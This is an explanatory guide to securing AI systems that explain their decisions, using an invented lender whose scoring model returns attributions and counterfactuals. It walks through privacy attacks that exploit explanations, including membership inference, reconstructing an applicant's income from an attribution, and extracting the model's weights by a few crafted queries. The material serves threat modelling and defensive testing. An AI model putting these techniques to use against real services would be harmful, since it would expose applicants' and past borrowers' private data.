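# Securing an AI system that explains its decisions to users

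## What an explanation adds to the system that must be protected

An explanation is anything an AI system releases, beyond the output itself, to show why it gave that output. A bank's software may return "refused" with a list of the facts that counted against the applicant. A chatbot may show a short account of how it reached its answer, or a link to the page it relied on. The field that builds tools to produce explanations is called explainable AI.

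People affected by a decision want an explanation so that they can understand the decision, contest it or learn what would change it (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). Some laws also call for one. Developers want explanations so that they can check what a model relies on. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a text classifier with 94% accuracy in testing and found that it separated atheist from Christian newsgroup posts by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject.

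The price is a larger attack surface. The US standards agency NIST defines that term, in its glossary entry *attack surface*, as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A service that returns only a decision offers its users little to work on: an input goes in, and a label or a score comes out. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, write the addition as

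e(x) = φ(f, x; R)

Here x is the input, f is the trained model, and φ is the explainer, the software that computes the explanation e(x). R stands for whatever else the explainer uses, such as training records, the model's internal derivatives, or reference data (records with which it compares the case). An attacker who holds e(x) may learn something about any of these. The explainer also needs access to x, f and R while the service runs. The attack surface therefore grows in two places. Users receive a second output that is richer than the first, and the operator runs an extra program with access to the model and often to personal data.

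Explaining decisions usually involves storing data about them. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, treats explanation in a running system as a separate service that collects and keeps evidence of what the system did, including logs of the time, the software versions and the data involved. ETSI accepts that openness may make a system easier to attack, and responds with Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The analogy is limited because an explanation of a person's case includes some of that person's data, whereas a cipher's key never has to be disclosed. ETSI itself says that methods for being open without exposing the model to theft are still being studied.

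### A lender that explains its decisions

Consider an invented lender. It has trained a model on the files of past borrowers, and the model scores each applicant on four features: income, debt, late payments and years at the current address. The lender approves anyone who scores 580 or more. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the score be a plain weighted sum that starts from 510 points. One applicant's case looks like this:

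| Feature | Points | Average past borrower | Applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +4 per £1,000 | £38,000 | £32,000 | −24 |
| Debt | −5 per £1,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 | −10 |
| Late payments | −30 each | 1 | 2 | −30 |
| Years at address | +3 per year | 6 | 4 | −6 |

The average past borrower scores 600. The four attributions add up to −70, so this applicant scores 530, and the lender refuses the loan.

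The lender sends every applicant an attribution report with the numbers in the last column and keeps a copy. On request, it also provides a counterfactual, a similar application that it would have approved. Brokers, who apply on behalf of clients, see these explanations through a web portal. An outside auditor checks the model for unfair treatment and has wider access than any applicant or broker.

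### Scores for each feature

The lender's report is a feature attribution, which lists how much each input feature moved the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a common method for computing attributions. SHAP starts from the model's average output, then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and measures how much the expected output changes at each step. In most models, the change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The attributions and the average output always add up to the model's actual output.

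For a weighted sum of independent features, this calculation reduces to the feature's weight times the applicant's value minus the average, which for income is 4 × (32 − 38) = −24. For a more complicated model, the explainer usually has to query the model. Most models cannot accept an input with blanks, so the explainer fills in the unknown features with values from reference data, often drawn from the training set. Four features make 16 combinations of known and unknown, so with 100 reference records, an exact calculation for one applicant takes about 1,500 calls to the model. Approximate versions need fewer calls, but the explainer still needs query access and a set of real or realistic records.

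Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's method, LIME, only needs to query the model. It makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took around ten minutes. A single user request can therefore trigger thousands of calls to the model, so any limit on how often an account may query the model has to exempt the explainer.

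Gradient methods need much less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for each pixel in an image classifier's input, using one backward pass through the network. They displayed the sizes as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest areas are those that most affect the classification. Pachl, Langer and colleagues note in *A View on Vulnerabilites* that gradient methods require access to the model's internals, whereas LIME needs only its outputs. Gradients also show how differently two numerical explanations can behave. The lender's gradient would be +4, −5, −30 and +3 for every applicant, and these numbers are the model's own weights.

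### Nearby cases, training records and simplified models

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual with a loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and did not get it, and would have been offered it on £45,000. To find such a case, they hold the model fixed and search for an alternative input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output y′, and the second penalises moving away from the real applicant. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. To calculate the distance d, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and add up the results, which favours answers that alter only a few features.

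Suppose the lender's typical spread is £8,000 for income, £4,000 for debt, one late payment and three years at an address. The refused applicant is 50 points short. Raising income to £44,500 closes the gap at a distance of about 1.6. Removing both late payments is a distance of 2, and the changes needed in the remaining features are larger. The applicant therefore receives the figure of £44,500.

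This form of the search uses gradients, but an explainer can also find counterfactuals by repeated queries. Both approaches need a dataset to measure the spread. Other methods show existing records instead of constructing examples. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, points out that these records may come straight from the training set, in which case one customer sees another customer's file. Counterfactuals can also reveal facts about the model that its owner has not disclosed. When Wachter and colleagues ran their method on a network that predicted law students' grades, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race.

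Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training records behind it. They estimate how the model's error on a case would change if a particular record had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model once per record would measure this directly but take too much computation. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, instead use the model's first and second derivatives, and for a simple classifier of handwritten digits their estimates closely matched real retraining. The explainer has to hold the model's parameters and the training data itself, which is more than any other numerical method requires. At the lender, the explanation would be a list of past borrowers.

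All of these methods explain one case at a time. A simplified global model covers the whole range of cases. It is a small, readable model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate the large one. Building it requires queries to the large model and a representative set of inputs. Once the operator publishes it, anyone can run it any number of times, and controls on the original service do not apply to it.

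### Written reasoning and cited sources

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the full text of that reasoning is called the reasoning trace. No separate explainer is needed to produce it. Its contents are harder to predict than those of a column of four numbers, because a trace can repeat anything the model has read while working, including the operator's private instructions or a document about another person.

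Providers often show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw reasoning. Anthropic returns only a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the customer's software passes back unchanged as the conversation continues. According to Anthropic's guide to building with extended thinking, a different model from the one answering writes the summary, which adds a component with access to the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also says that users see reasoning only in summarised form, for safety. This changes when a company publishes the model itself. OpenAI's hosted models do not return the full reasoning, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return it from the company's downloadable model.

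A cited source is a document or passage that the system presents in support of an answer. Typically the software searches a collection, passes the results to the language model, and displays links beside the answer. This requires read access to the documents and to a search index built from them. If the search runs with the operator's permissions rather than the user's, a citation can show users a document they could not have opened themselves.

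### What can go wrong

Pachl and colleagues separate attacks on explanations from attacks that explanations assist. Most of the privacy research concerns the second kind. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, which in the lender's case would show that a named person had once borrowed there. Record reconstruction means working out all or part of the private input that an explainer used to compute an explanation. For example, anyone who knows the lender's weight and average for income can turn −24 back into £32,000. Model extraction means building a copy of a model from what it returns. Evasion means altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output, and an explanation can indicate which alteration would work.

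An attacker can also target the explanation itself. To falsify an explanation, the attacker tampers with the input, the model or the explainer so that the stated reasons mislead while the output stays the same. Pachl and colleagues give the example of a cancer scan on which the diagnosis is unchanged but the highlighted region has moved, so that a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. An attacker can also use an ordinary break-in to compromise the supporting systems, which are the explainer's account, the reference data, the stored reports and the outside software on which they depend.

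### Differential privacy

The best-known formal defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an organisation releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record, and a procedure M with some randomness in it, such as training a model with added noise. M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

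Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

This means that the presence of that person's record cannot make any result much more likely or, since D and D′ can swap places, much less likely. Epsilon sets the size of the allowed change. At 0.1, the record's presence can multiply the probability of a result by about 1.1. At 1 it can multiply it by about 2.7, and at 8 by nearly 3,000, which is a weak guarantee. Practical training methods often add a small allowance, delta, for cases in which the limit fails. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guide to judging such guarantees.

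The guarantee covers only the data used to train the model. If the lender trains its model this way and the explainer uses no other private data except the applicant's own details, the explanations cannot weaken the protection of past borrowers. But Oksuz and colleagues stress that private training does not cover reference data that the explainer reads separately, and it does not stop anyone from copying the model. Nor does it protect the applicant, who was never in the training data and whose income someone may still be able to work out from the report.

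## Mapping the components, recipients and routes of exposure

Securing an AI system that explains its decisions starts with an inventory of every component that computes or stores an explanation, every person or company that receives one, and what each recipient could already see. ETSI bases its version on ZT-Kipling, a method that combines zero trust (checking every access, even from inside the network) with six question words from a verse by Rudyard Kipling. The team decides what it has to protect and maps how data flows to, through and from each asset. It then asks what each asset is, why it is there, when it is available, how it operates, where it is and who owns it. It also asks similar questions about everyone who uses the asset.

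### One request, step by step

The refused applicant with an income of £32,000 might apply through a broker. The broker types the four facts into the web portal, and the model returns a score of 530. The explainer reads 100 past borrowers' records from the reference data and queries the model to compute the attributions. It stores the result in a short-term cache, so that reloading the page doesn't repeat the calculation, and writes a permanent copy to the report store. The server logs the request and the response. The broker reads the report on screen, downloads it and emails it to the applicant. At the end of the week, the lender sends all the week's attributions to an outside vendor, which checks whether the model has begun to rely on different features.

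Data reaches someone with different rights at eight points:

| Handover | What passes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant to broker | The four facts | A second person holds them |
| Broker to portal | The four facts | The lender's staff and software can read them |
| Reference data to explainer | 100 past borrowers' records | Software that serves outsiders can read customers' files |
| Explainer to cache | Attributions, filed by application number | Anyone with the number can fetch them, unless the cache checks the account |
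| Explainer to report store | A permanent copy | Complaints staff and the auditor can read it |
| Server to logs | The request and the response | Engineers with no right to open loan files can read both |
| Portal to broker | The report | The lender no longer controls the copy |
| Lender to vendor | A week of attributions | Another company's staff and storage hold them |

Commercial services work in much the same way. In *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer's application sends a request to an endpoint, the address where a hosted model receives requests. The explainer calls the model for predictions, computes the attributions and returns them. According to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*, the prediction and the attributions come back in one response, and an optional field in the request overrides the endpoint's own setting for explanations.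 The inventory therefore has to record which accounts can set that field, because those accounts can still get explanations after an operator turns them off in the endpoint's configuration.

Some copies are easy to miss. AWS's *ClarifyShapBaselineConfig* requires the operator to supply reference data, either as a storage address or inside the configuration. If the data is inside the configuration, engineers who copy the configuration to another system also copy the records. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Model Explainability Monitor for Batch Transform* describes a scheduled monitoring job that reads captured data from storage and produces attribution reports that staff can export. The job runs whether or not any customer has requested an explanation.

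The software library that computes SHAP attributions adds another route of exposure. According to its documentation, the reference data can be the whole training set for small problems. The library also has a function that saves the explainer to a file, with settings for including the model and the component that uses the reference data to fill in missing features. One file on a developer's laptop could therefore hold both the lender's model and its past borrowers' records.

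The inventory should also note what each report contains. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, point out that a Google demonstration showed only attributions, while demonstrations from IBM and the SHAP library also showed the person's private features. Someone who steals a report of the second type can read those features directly, without having to infer them from the attributions.

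### Five routes to an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker obtains the explanation. They reviewed 25 studies, with 13 on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on reconstructing private inputs (one study is counted twice). They included a study only if the attack used an explanation and the study described the attacker in enough detail for them to identify the route. They started from papers they had already collected, followed the references in earlier surveys and checked for new work until 2 August 2026. Allana and colleagues searched more systematically, screening 1,943 publications and selecting 57, but their search stopped at the end of 2024. Oksuz and colleagues may have missed some attacks, and they found little research on language models.

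Most of the studies concern explanations that a service returns on request. At the lender, a broker submits an application and receives the attributions. The broker can also submit applications for invented people, chosen for what their explanations will show about the model.

An attacker can also *compute the explanation*. SHAP needs only query access and some reference data, so a broker who receives only scores can run it against the portal with made-up records. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a system that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. They trained a substitute model on their own pictures and computed its explanations. They then trained a second network to predict those explanations from the real system's output, and fed the predicted explanation into a third network that reconstructed the face. The reconstructions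 were nearly as good as those from a system that released its explanations.

Zhao and colleagues also consider explanations *leaked from someone else's report*, through a break-in at a data store, interception on the network or a post on social media. Luo and colleagues add that companies may send unencrypted explanations to outside providers because they underestimate how sensitive the numbers are. In the lender's case, the report could leak from the broker's sent mail.

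Some explanations are *taken with insider access*. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) uses influence functions to test whether a record was in the training data, by estimating the record's effect on the model's error on that same record. No applicant or broker has the model parameters this requires, but the lender's auditor might. ETSI considers it reasonable for a high-risk system to be fully open to its assessors. A lender that agrees to a thorough audit therefore opens this route deliberately, and a contractor at the audit firm could misuse it.

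The last route is a simplified model published for anyone to download, such as a short decision tree on the lender's website. Once people have downloaded copies, the lender can't recall them.

The evidence behind the five routes is uneven. In the review's tables, three studies use another person's leaked report, while the insider and published-model routes have one study each. These counts reflect what researchers chose to test, so a lender can't use them to judge how often each route occurs in practice.

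### What switching off the endpoint leaves open

After a security scare, the lender might stop returning explanations. This closes the first route, provided no account can override the setting. It does not affect reports already in the store, the logs, the vendor's files and brokers' mailboxes, nor does it change the auditor's access or the published tree.

Nor does it stop a broker from computing explanations. If the portal still returns scores, five applications are enough to recover every weight in the lender's model. The broker submits the refused case, which scores 530, and then changes one feature at a time:

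| Change to the application | New score | Weight revealed |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 more income | 534 | +4 |
| £1,000 more debt | 525 | −5 |
| One more late payment | 500 | −30 |
| One more year at the address | 533 | +3 |

Suppose the lender also hides the score and returns only "approved" or "refused". The broker can still search for the income at which the answer changes. Starting with the range from £32,000 to £64,000 and halving it with each application, the broker finds after six tries that the model refuses £44,000 and approves £44,500, which is the counterfactual the lender had stopped providing. A more complicated model would take more applications and give a less exact answer, but Oksuz and colleagues conclude that disabling explanations alone does not close this route. The lender would also have to limit what its predictions reveal.

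### Describing the attacker

Security researchers usually call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can only use the service, and "white-box" if the attacker can see inside the model. Oksuz and colleagues consider these labels too coarse for systems with explanations because they don't separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the service returns. They give the example of a service, studied by Milli and colleagues, that hides its parameters but returns the gradient with each output. This is black-box by the usual definition, but at the lender a single response would contain all four of the model's weights. Calling the attack white-box would also be wrong, since the attacker never opens the model file.

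The reviewers replace the two labels with six items:

T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

G is the attacker's goal and the asset at risk. K_M is what the attacker knows about the model, and O is the ordinary output, such as a score or a yes-or-no decision. A_E is the route to the explanation. K_D is any other data the attacker holds, and Q covers how many queries the attacker can make and whether each can depend on earlier answers. Two attacks are comparable only if they match on the items that matter for their goal.

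The description also has to name three parties: the caller who requests the explanation, the person whose case it explains, and the attacker. In many studies, one person fills all three roles, such as a researcher who submits a record and attacks the reply. In the lender's case, they can all be different. A broker requests a report about a client and saves it in a mailbox, where someone who has stolen the password reads it. The client did nothing, and a check on who may request explanations would have approved the request because the broker was entitled to the report.

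Luo and colleagues build their attack around a loan platform of this kind. Their attacker sends invented applications to the platform and studies how the attributions vary with the inputs, then obtains a real customer's report and uses it to infer that customer's private details. They test one attacker with a dataset resembling real applicants and another with no background data, each allowed about 100 queries. None of those queries concerns the victim, so the lender would find nothing unusual in the victim's file. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against an attacker who only sees predictions and explanations and can't submit inputs, so limiting requests would not help.

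### Measuring what the explanation adds

A successful attack on an explained system doesn't show that the explanation was to blame, because the prediction alone might have been enough. Oksuz and colleagues define the added leakage as a difference:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures how well the attack A succeeds. In the first term, the attacker has the ordinary output o, the explanation e, prior knowledge K and a query allowance Q. The second term is for the same attacker without the explanation. If M measures an error, lower is better for the attacker, so the sign is reversed.

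To see why K has to stay fixed, suppose a thief wants to know applicants' incomes to the nearest £1,000 and already knows the lender's weight and average for income. The attribution lets the thief get every income right. If the thief would be right 10% of the time with only the score, the added leakage is 90 percentage points. For another thief who has stolen the applicants' payslips, the added leakage is zero, because that thief is right every time with or without the attribution. A tester who gave the payslips only to the attacker who has the attribution would mistake what the payslips revealed for leakage from the attribution.

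Differences in the number of queries can mislead in the same way, since a copy of a model trained on 1,000 answers will usually be better than one trained on 100. Oksuz and colleagues found this problem in a membership attack by Liu and colleagues, which combined explanations with a new method of repeated queries. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so only part of the improvement came from the explanations. For model extraction, a tester can either fix the number of queries and compare the quality of the copies, or fix the quality and count the queries each attacker needs.

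A "query" can also mean either a user's request or a single evaluation of the model. By default, SHAP evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features, or 2,248 times per explanation for a model with 100 features. An account limited to 50 requests a day could therefore trigger about 112,000 evaluations. The attacker sees only the 50 final reports, so the larger figure measures the load on the server and is a poor measure of how much has leaked. Oksuz and colleagues recommend stating both counts, along with how many values each response contains and how precise they are.

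Even a small number of allowed requests may be enough for a membership attack. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three of the reviewers, describes one that needs a single request per target. The attacker first has to calibrate it on records already known to be inside or outside the training data. About 100 such records gave the best results, and 30 were enough for the attack to work. Earlier attacks that used only the predicted label needed many requests per person or a large amount of work beforehand, so a limit designed to stop them could fail to stop this one.

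### The lender's threat table

Suppose that the portal allows each broker account 50 applications a day and that the lender has published its simplified decision tree. The completed table looks like this:

| Asset | Attacker | Route | Prior knowledge | Query allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant's income and debt | Thief with a broker's mailbox and portal passwords | Leaked from someone else's report | None at first; learns from invented applications how attributions follow inputs | About 100 applications, or two days on one account |
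| Whether a named person once borrowed | Broker paid by an investigator | Returned on request, as a counterfactual | The person's details, and 30 to 100 people whose borrowing history the broker knows | One or two days to calibrate, then one request per person |
| The scoring model | Rival lender with a broker account | Returned on request | Feature names and their usual ranges | 50 a day, more with extra accounts |
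| The scoring model, with explanations off | The same rival | Computed by the attacker | The same, from old reports | The same |
| The soundness of loan decisions | Applicant willing to lie about income | Returned on request, as a counterfactual | None | One request |
| Past borrowers' records | Contractor at the audit firm | Taken with insider access | The model file and the reference data | No limit |
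| Whether a named person once borrowed | Anyone | Published with the decision tree | The person's details | No limit, on the attacker's own computer |

The scoring model and the fact that someone has borrowed each have two rows because each can be exposed by different routes, and a control that works on one route may do nothing on the other. The allowances are per account, so the lender also needs to know how easily one person can open several accounts.

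A poor inventory often stops at the portal and omits the broker's downloads and the reports that brokers forward by email. It also commonly omits logs, even though the lender may delete reports after a year and keep the same attributions in its logs for much longer. ETSI requires the system's documentation to identify which events the system logs, so a reviewer can compare the documentation with the logs. Other warning signs are a component with no named owner, a vendor entry that doesn't state what the vendor receives, and a threat described only as "black-box".

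One practical check is to search for every copy of a single real report, including those in backups, test systems and the vendor's files. Luo and colleagues argue that the right to be forgotten should extend to explanations. A lender that can't find every copy of a report can't delete them all when the applicant asks.

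## Testing what explanations reveal about people

Two of the risks in the lender's threat table threaten people directly, and they need separate tests because they affect different groups. Membership inference threatens past borrowers, whose files trained the model. Record reconstruction threatens anyone whose case has been explained, including refused applicants whose files the lender never used for training.

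### Why training records stand out

A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its error on the training records. A model with many parameters can also fit the quirks of individual records, which is called overfitting. Reducing the error on a record tends to push the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the decision changes) away from that record. The records of members, the people in the training data, therefore tend to lie well inside the approved or refused region, where a small change to the input barely affects the output. Other people's records are more often near the boundary, where the output changes steeply.

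Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used this difference to attack gradient explanations. They measured how much the numbers within one explanation vary:

Var(v) = Σ (vᵢ − μ)²

Here vᵢ is the gradient for feature i, and μ is the average gradient in that explanation. If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the person is a member. Suppose the lender replaced its weighted sum with a neural network, and one applicant's four gradients were 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Their variance is 0.1. An applicant with gradients ten times as large has a variance of 10 and is less likely to be a past borrower.

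A counterfactual provides a similar clue. Its distance from the original record approximates the record's distance from the decision boundary, so an unusually distant counterfactual suggests that the record was in the training data.

The lender's current model reveals little by either measure. Its gradients are the same for everyone (+4, −5, −30 and +3). Its counterfactual for a refused applicant raises the income until the score reaches 580, so the distance is the shortfall in points divided by 32 (four points per £1,000, times the typical spread of £8,000). A broker who already sees the score learns nothing more about membership from that distance. The risk would grow if the lender moved to a more flexible model with hundreds of features.

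### Attribution variance in practice

Shokri and colleagues tested six datasets. For most of them, they trained 100 models, each on half of a set of records, and had the attack sort the records into members and non-members. A real attacker has to choose the threshold between the two groups without knowing which records are members. To do this, the attacker can train their own models, called shadow models, on similar data and learn how members differ from non-members. Three shadow models gave a nearly ideal threshold.

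| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Variance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories (Purchase) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Failed |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Failed |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | Failed |
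| US census records (Adult) | 14 | 85% | 85% | Failed |

The two successes came from models that did far better on their training records than on new ones. The photograph models overfitted too, but gradient variance differs so much from picture to picture that it hid any difference between training pictures and new ones. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no relationship between gradient size and membership in the training data when records had 100 features or fewer. A relationship appeared at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 features and weakened beyond that, as the models stopped learning even their training data.

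These attacks are weaker evidence that explanations cause harm than their success suggests. Attackers who knew the model's error on each record did no better when they also had the explanation. The explanation matters more when a service returns only a decision and its reasons, because an attacker can't calculate the error without seeing a score.

Shokri and colleagues also attacked LIME and did no better than guessing. Each LIME explanation took seconds to compute, so they used small models trained on 1,000 records. The result is weak evidence that LIME is safe, because the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data at that scale.

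Hamdache and colleagues later showed that LIME explanations can reveal membership after all. Their attack, XposedMIA, ignores variance. The small linear model that LIME fits around each case has a boundary of its own, so the attacker can calculate the distance to it directly:

d = |f(x) − 0.5| / ‖e‖

f(x) is the small model's output for the person, and ‖e‖ is the overall size of its coefficients. With this distance, the attack classified 85% of candidates correctly on the shopping data and 64% on the Texas data. On the census data, members and non-members overlapped too much to separate. The two teams trained different models, but the likeliest reason for the change is that the earlier attack calculated the wrong quantity from the explanation. A tester who finds no leakage has therefore ruled out one attack, and should try several before relying on the result.

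### Distance to a counterfactual

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested attackers who receive a single counterfactual per person. They trained a neural network on 5,000 records from each dataset and generated counterfactuals by up to three methods. The dataset closest to the lender's case, HELOC, covers home equity lines of credit. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker trains shadow models without the target person's record, measures how far the counterfactual would be from that record under those models, and checks whether the real distance is unusual by comparison.

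| Data | Counterfactual method | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | Wachter and colleagues' gradient search | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| Home equity credit | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| Home equity credit | Generative model | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| US census | All three | 0.499–0.510 | 0.95–1.58% |
| Diabetic patients | Two (the generative model found none) | 0.505 | 1.13–1.59% |

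AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly labels as members. An attacker who guesses finds 1% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best attack on the credit data found about five times as many, while most results on the other two datasets were close to guessing.

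A tester needs both measures because an average over everyone can hide a small group whose membership is fairly easy to detect. In the random-search row, the AUC is 0.503, which is close to chance, but the attack found nearly four times as many members as guessing would at the 1% rate.

The best result also contradicts the usual explanation for the leak, because members were *closer* to their counterfactuals than other people were. The counterfactuals came from a generative model that learns what realistic records look like. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that its output resembles the records it learned from, and that this outweighs the effect of the boundary. A simpler attack that assumed members would be farther away scored an AUC of only 0.487 on the same counterfactuals. A tester who checks only whether members are farther away could therefore miss the largest leak, as could one who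 tests the model without its counterfactual generator.

Hamdache and colleagues' attack also uses the calibration records to determine whether members are nearer or farther than non-members. The attack classified 95.0% of candidates correctly on the shopping data and 82.0% on the Texas data when the counterfactuals came from Growing Spheres, a method that searches outwards from the record. On the census data, it classified 49% to 51% correctly across all three counterfactual methods.

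Their results show that a failed search for a counterfactual can leak membership, which a tester could easily overlook. Growing Spheres sometimes stops before it finds a counterfactual. On the Texas data it succeeded for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members, probably because members were farther from the boundary. If the lender's portal returned "no alternative found", that message alone would be evidence that the applicant was a past borrower.

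### How much the explanation contributes

In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues measured how much explanations contributed to their attack, and found that they accounted for only part of its success. The researchers used explanations of image classifiers to decide which pixels to alter. They replaced the most important pixels with blends of their neighbours, a few at a time, and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. They then repeated this starting with the least important pixels. When the most important pixels were replaced first, confidence fell faster for images the model had been trained on than for other images, perhaps because the model had learned to rely on those details during training.

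The version without explanations divided each picture into patches of similar colour or texture and altered a selection of those. The table shows the share of members found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with the range covering seven explanation methods:

| Dataset | Best standard attack using only the output | New attack without explanations | New attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
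| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger photograph set) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

Most of the tenfold improvement on CIFAR-100 came without any explanation, whereas all of the improvement on CINIC-10 required one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions differed in which areas of the picture they altered as well as in how they chose them, but it is much better than comparing the new attack only with older ones.

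Liu and colleagues also tried the attack with approximate explanations, computed on the attacker's own shadow model. On CIFAR-100 this version found 2.2% to 3.7% of members, fewer than the version with no explanations.

A more accurate explanation may also leak more. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of a picture, was the most accurate method in Liu and colleagues' tests, and their attack worked best against it. VarGrad was the least accurate and among the least useful to the attacker. But Shokri and colleagues' earlier attack failed against SmoothGrad, so a method's name is a poor guide to its risk. Oksuz and colleagues reach the same view, based partly on *DeepLeak* (2026), which studied 15 explanation methods and found that properties such as sensitivity predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

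Counterfactual explanations can make an attack more accurate. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack by Ezzeddine and colleagues on recordings of brain activity was 58% accurate without counterfactuals and 77% accurate with them. These figures come from one baseline setting in one preprint, so they may not be typical.

### Published explanation models

A simplified model that the lender publishes needs its own test. Allana and colleagues describe attacks by Naretto and colleagues on decision trees and on simplified models built by Trepan, an algorithm that extracts a tree from a larger model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacks showed that the simplified model can reveal more than the original classifier about whose records were in the training data. The leakage depended on how closely the simplified model imitated the original and how much it overfitted.

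As an example of the second cause, suppose one branch of the lender's published tree applies only to people with an income between £31,900 and £32,100, exactly two late payments and four years at the address. A branch that narrow probably exists because one or two past borrowers fit it. Before publishing the tree, the lender can count the training records behind each branch, although a reasonable count for every branch doesn't prove that the tree is safe.

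### How many accusations would be right

An attacker who accuses someone of having borrowed from the lender wants to know how likely the accusation is to be true. This depends on how many of the candidates are members, which researchers usually set at half. Let p be the share of candidates who are members, T the share of members found and F the false-alarm rate. The share of accusations that are right is

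pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

In Pawelczyk and colleagues' best result, T is 5.13% and F is 1%. Among 10,000 candidates of whom half are members, the attacker makes about 257 correct accusations and 50 false ones, so 84% are right. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the attacker makes about five correct accusations and 99 false ones, so 5% are right. T and F are the same in both cases, but in the second there are 9,900 non-members who could be falsely accused and only 100 members to find.

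| Attack | Members found | False alarms | Right if half are members | Right if one in ten is | Right if one in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, home equity credit | 5.13% | 1% | 84% | 36% | 5% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100, best method | 5.2% | 0.1% | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| Hamdache and colleagues, shopping data, Growing Spheres | 95% | about 5% | 95% | 68% | 16% |

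Hamdache and colleagues set their threshold so that the attack was about equally accurate for members and non-members, which puts the false-alarm rate near 5%. Their attack finds almost every member, but when members are rare, most of the people it flags are not members. Liu and colleagues' attack misses about 95% of members, but the people it does flag are more likely to be members. An attacker could lower XposedMIA's false-alarm rate by moving the threshold, but its main published results don't include the share of members it finds at very low false-alarm rates.

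A lender should choose p to match the threat. If an investigator checks names at random, perhaps one in a hundred will be a past borrower (p = 0.01). Someone with a stolen marketing list, on which half the people have already borrowed from the lender (p = 0.5), needs to learn much less from the explanation. Other evidence can also raise p for one person. If an investigator already thinks there is an even chance that a particular politician borrowed there, a positive result from the first attack in the table raises that chance to 84%.

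### Turning an attribution back into a fact

Record reconstruction can be exact, and it doesn't need an overfitted model. In a weighted sum of independent features, revealing one feature changes only that feature's term, whatever the order, so its SHAP attribution is

attribution = w(x − mean)

where w is the weight and x is the person's value for that feature. Rearranging gives

x = mean + attribution / w

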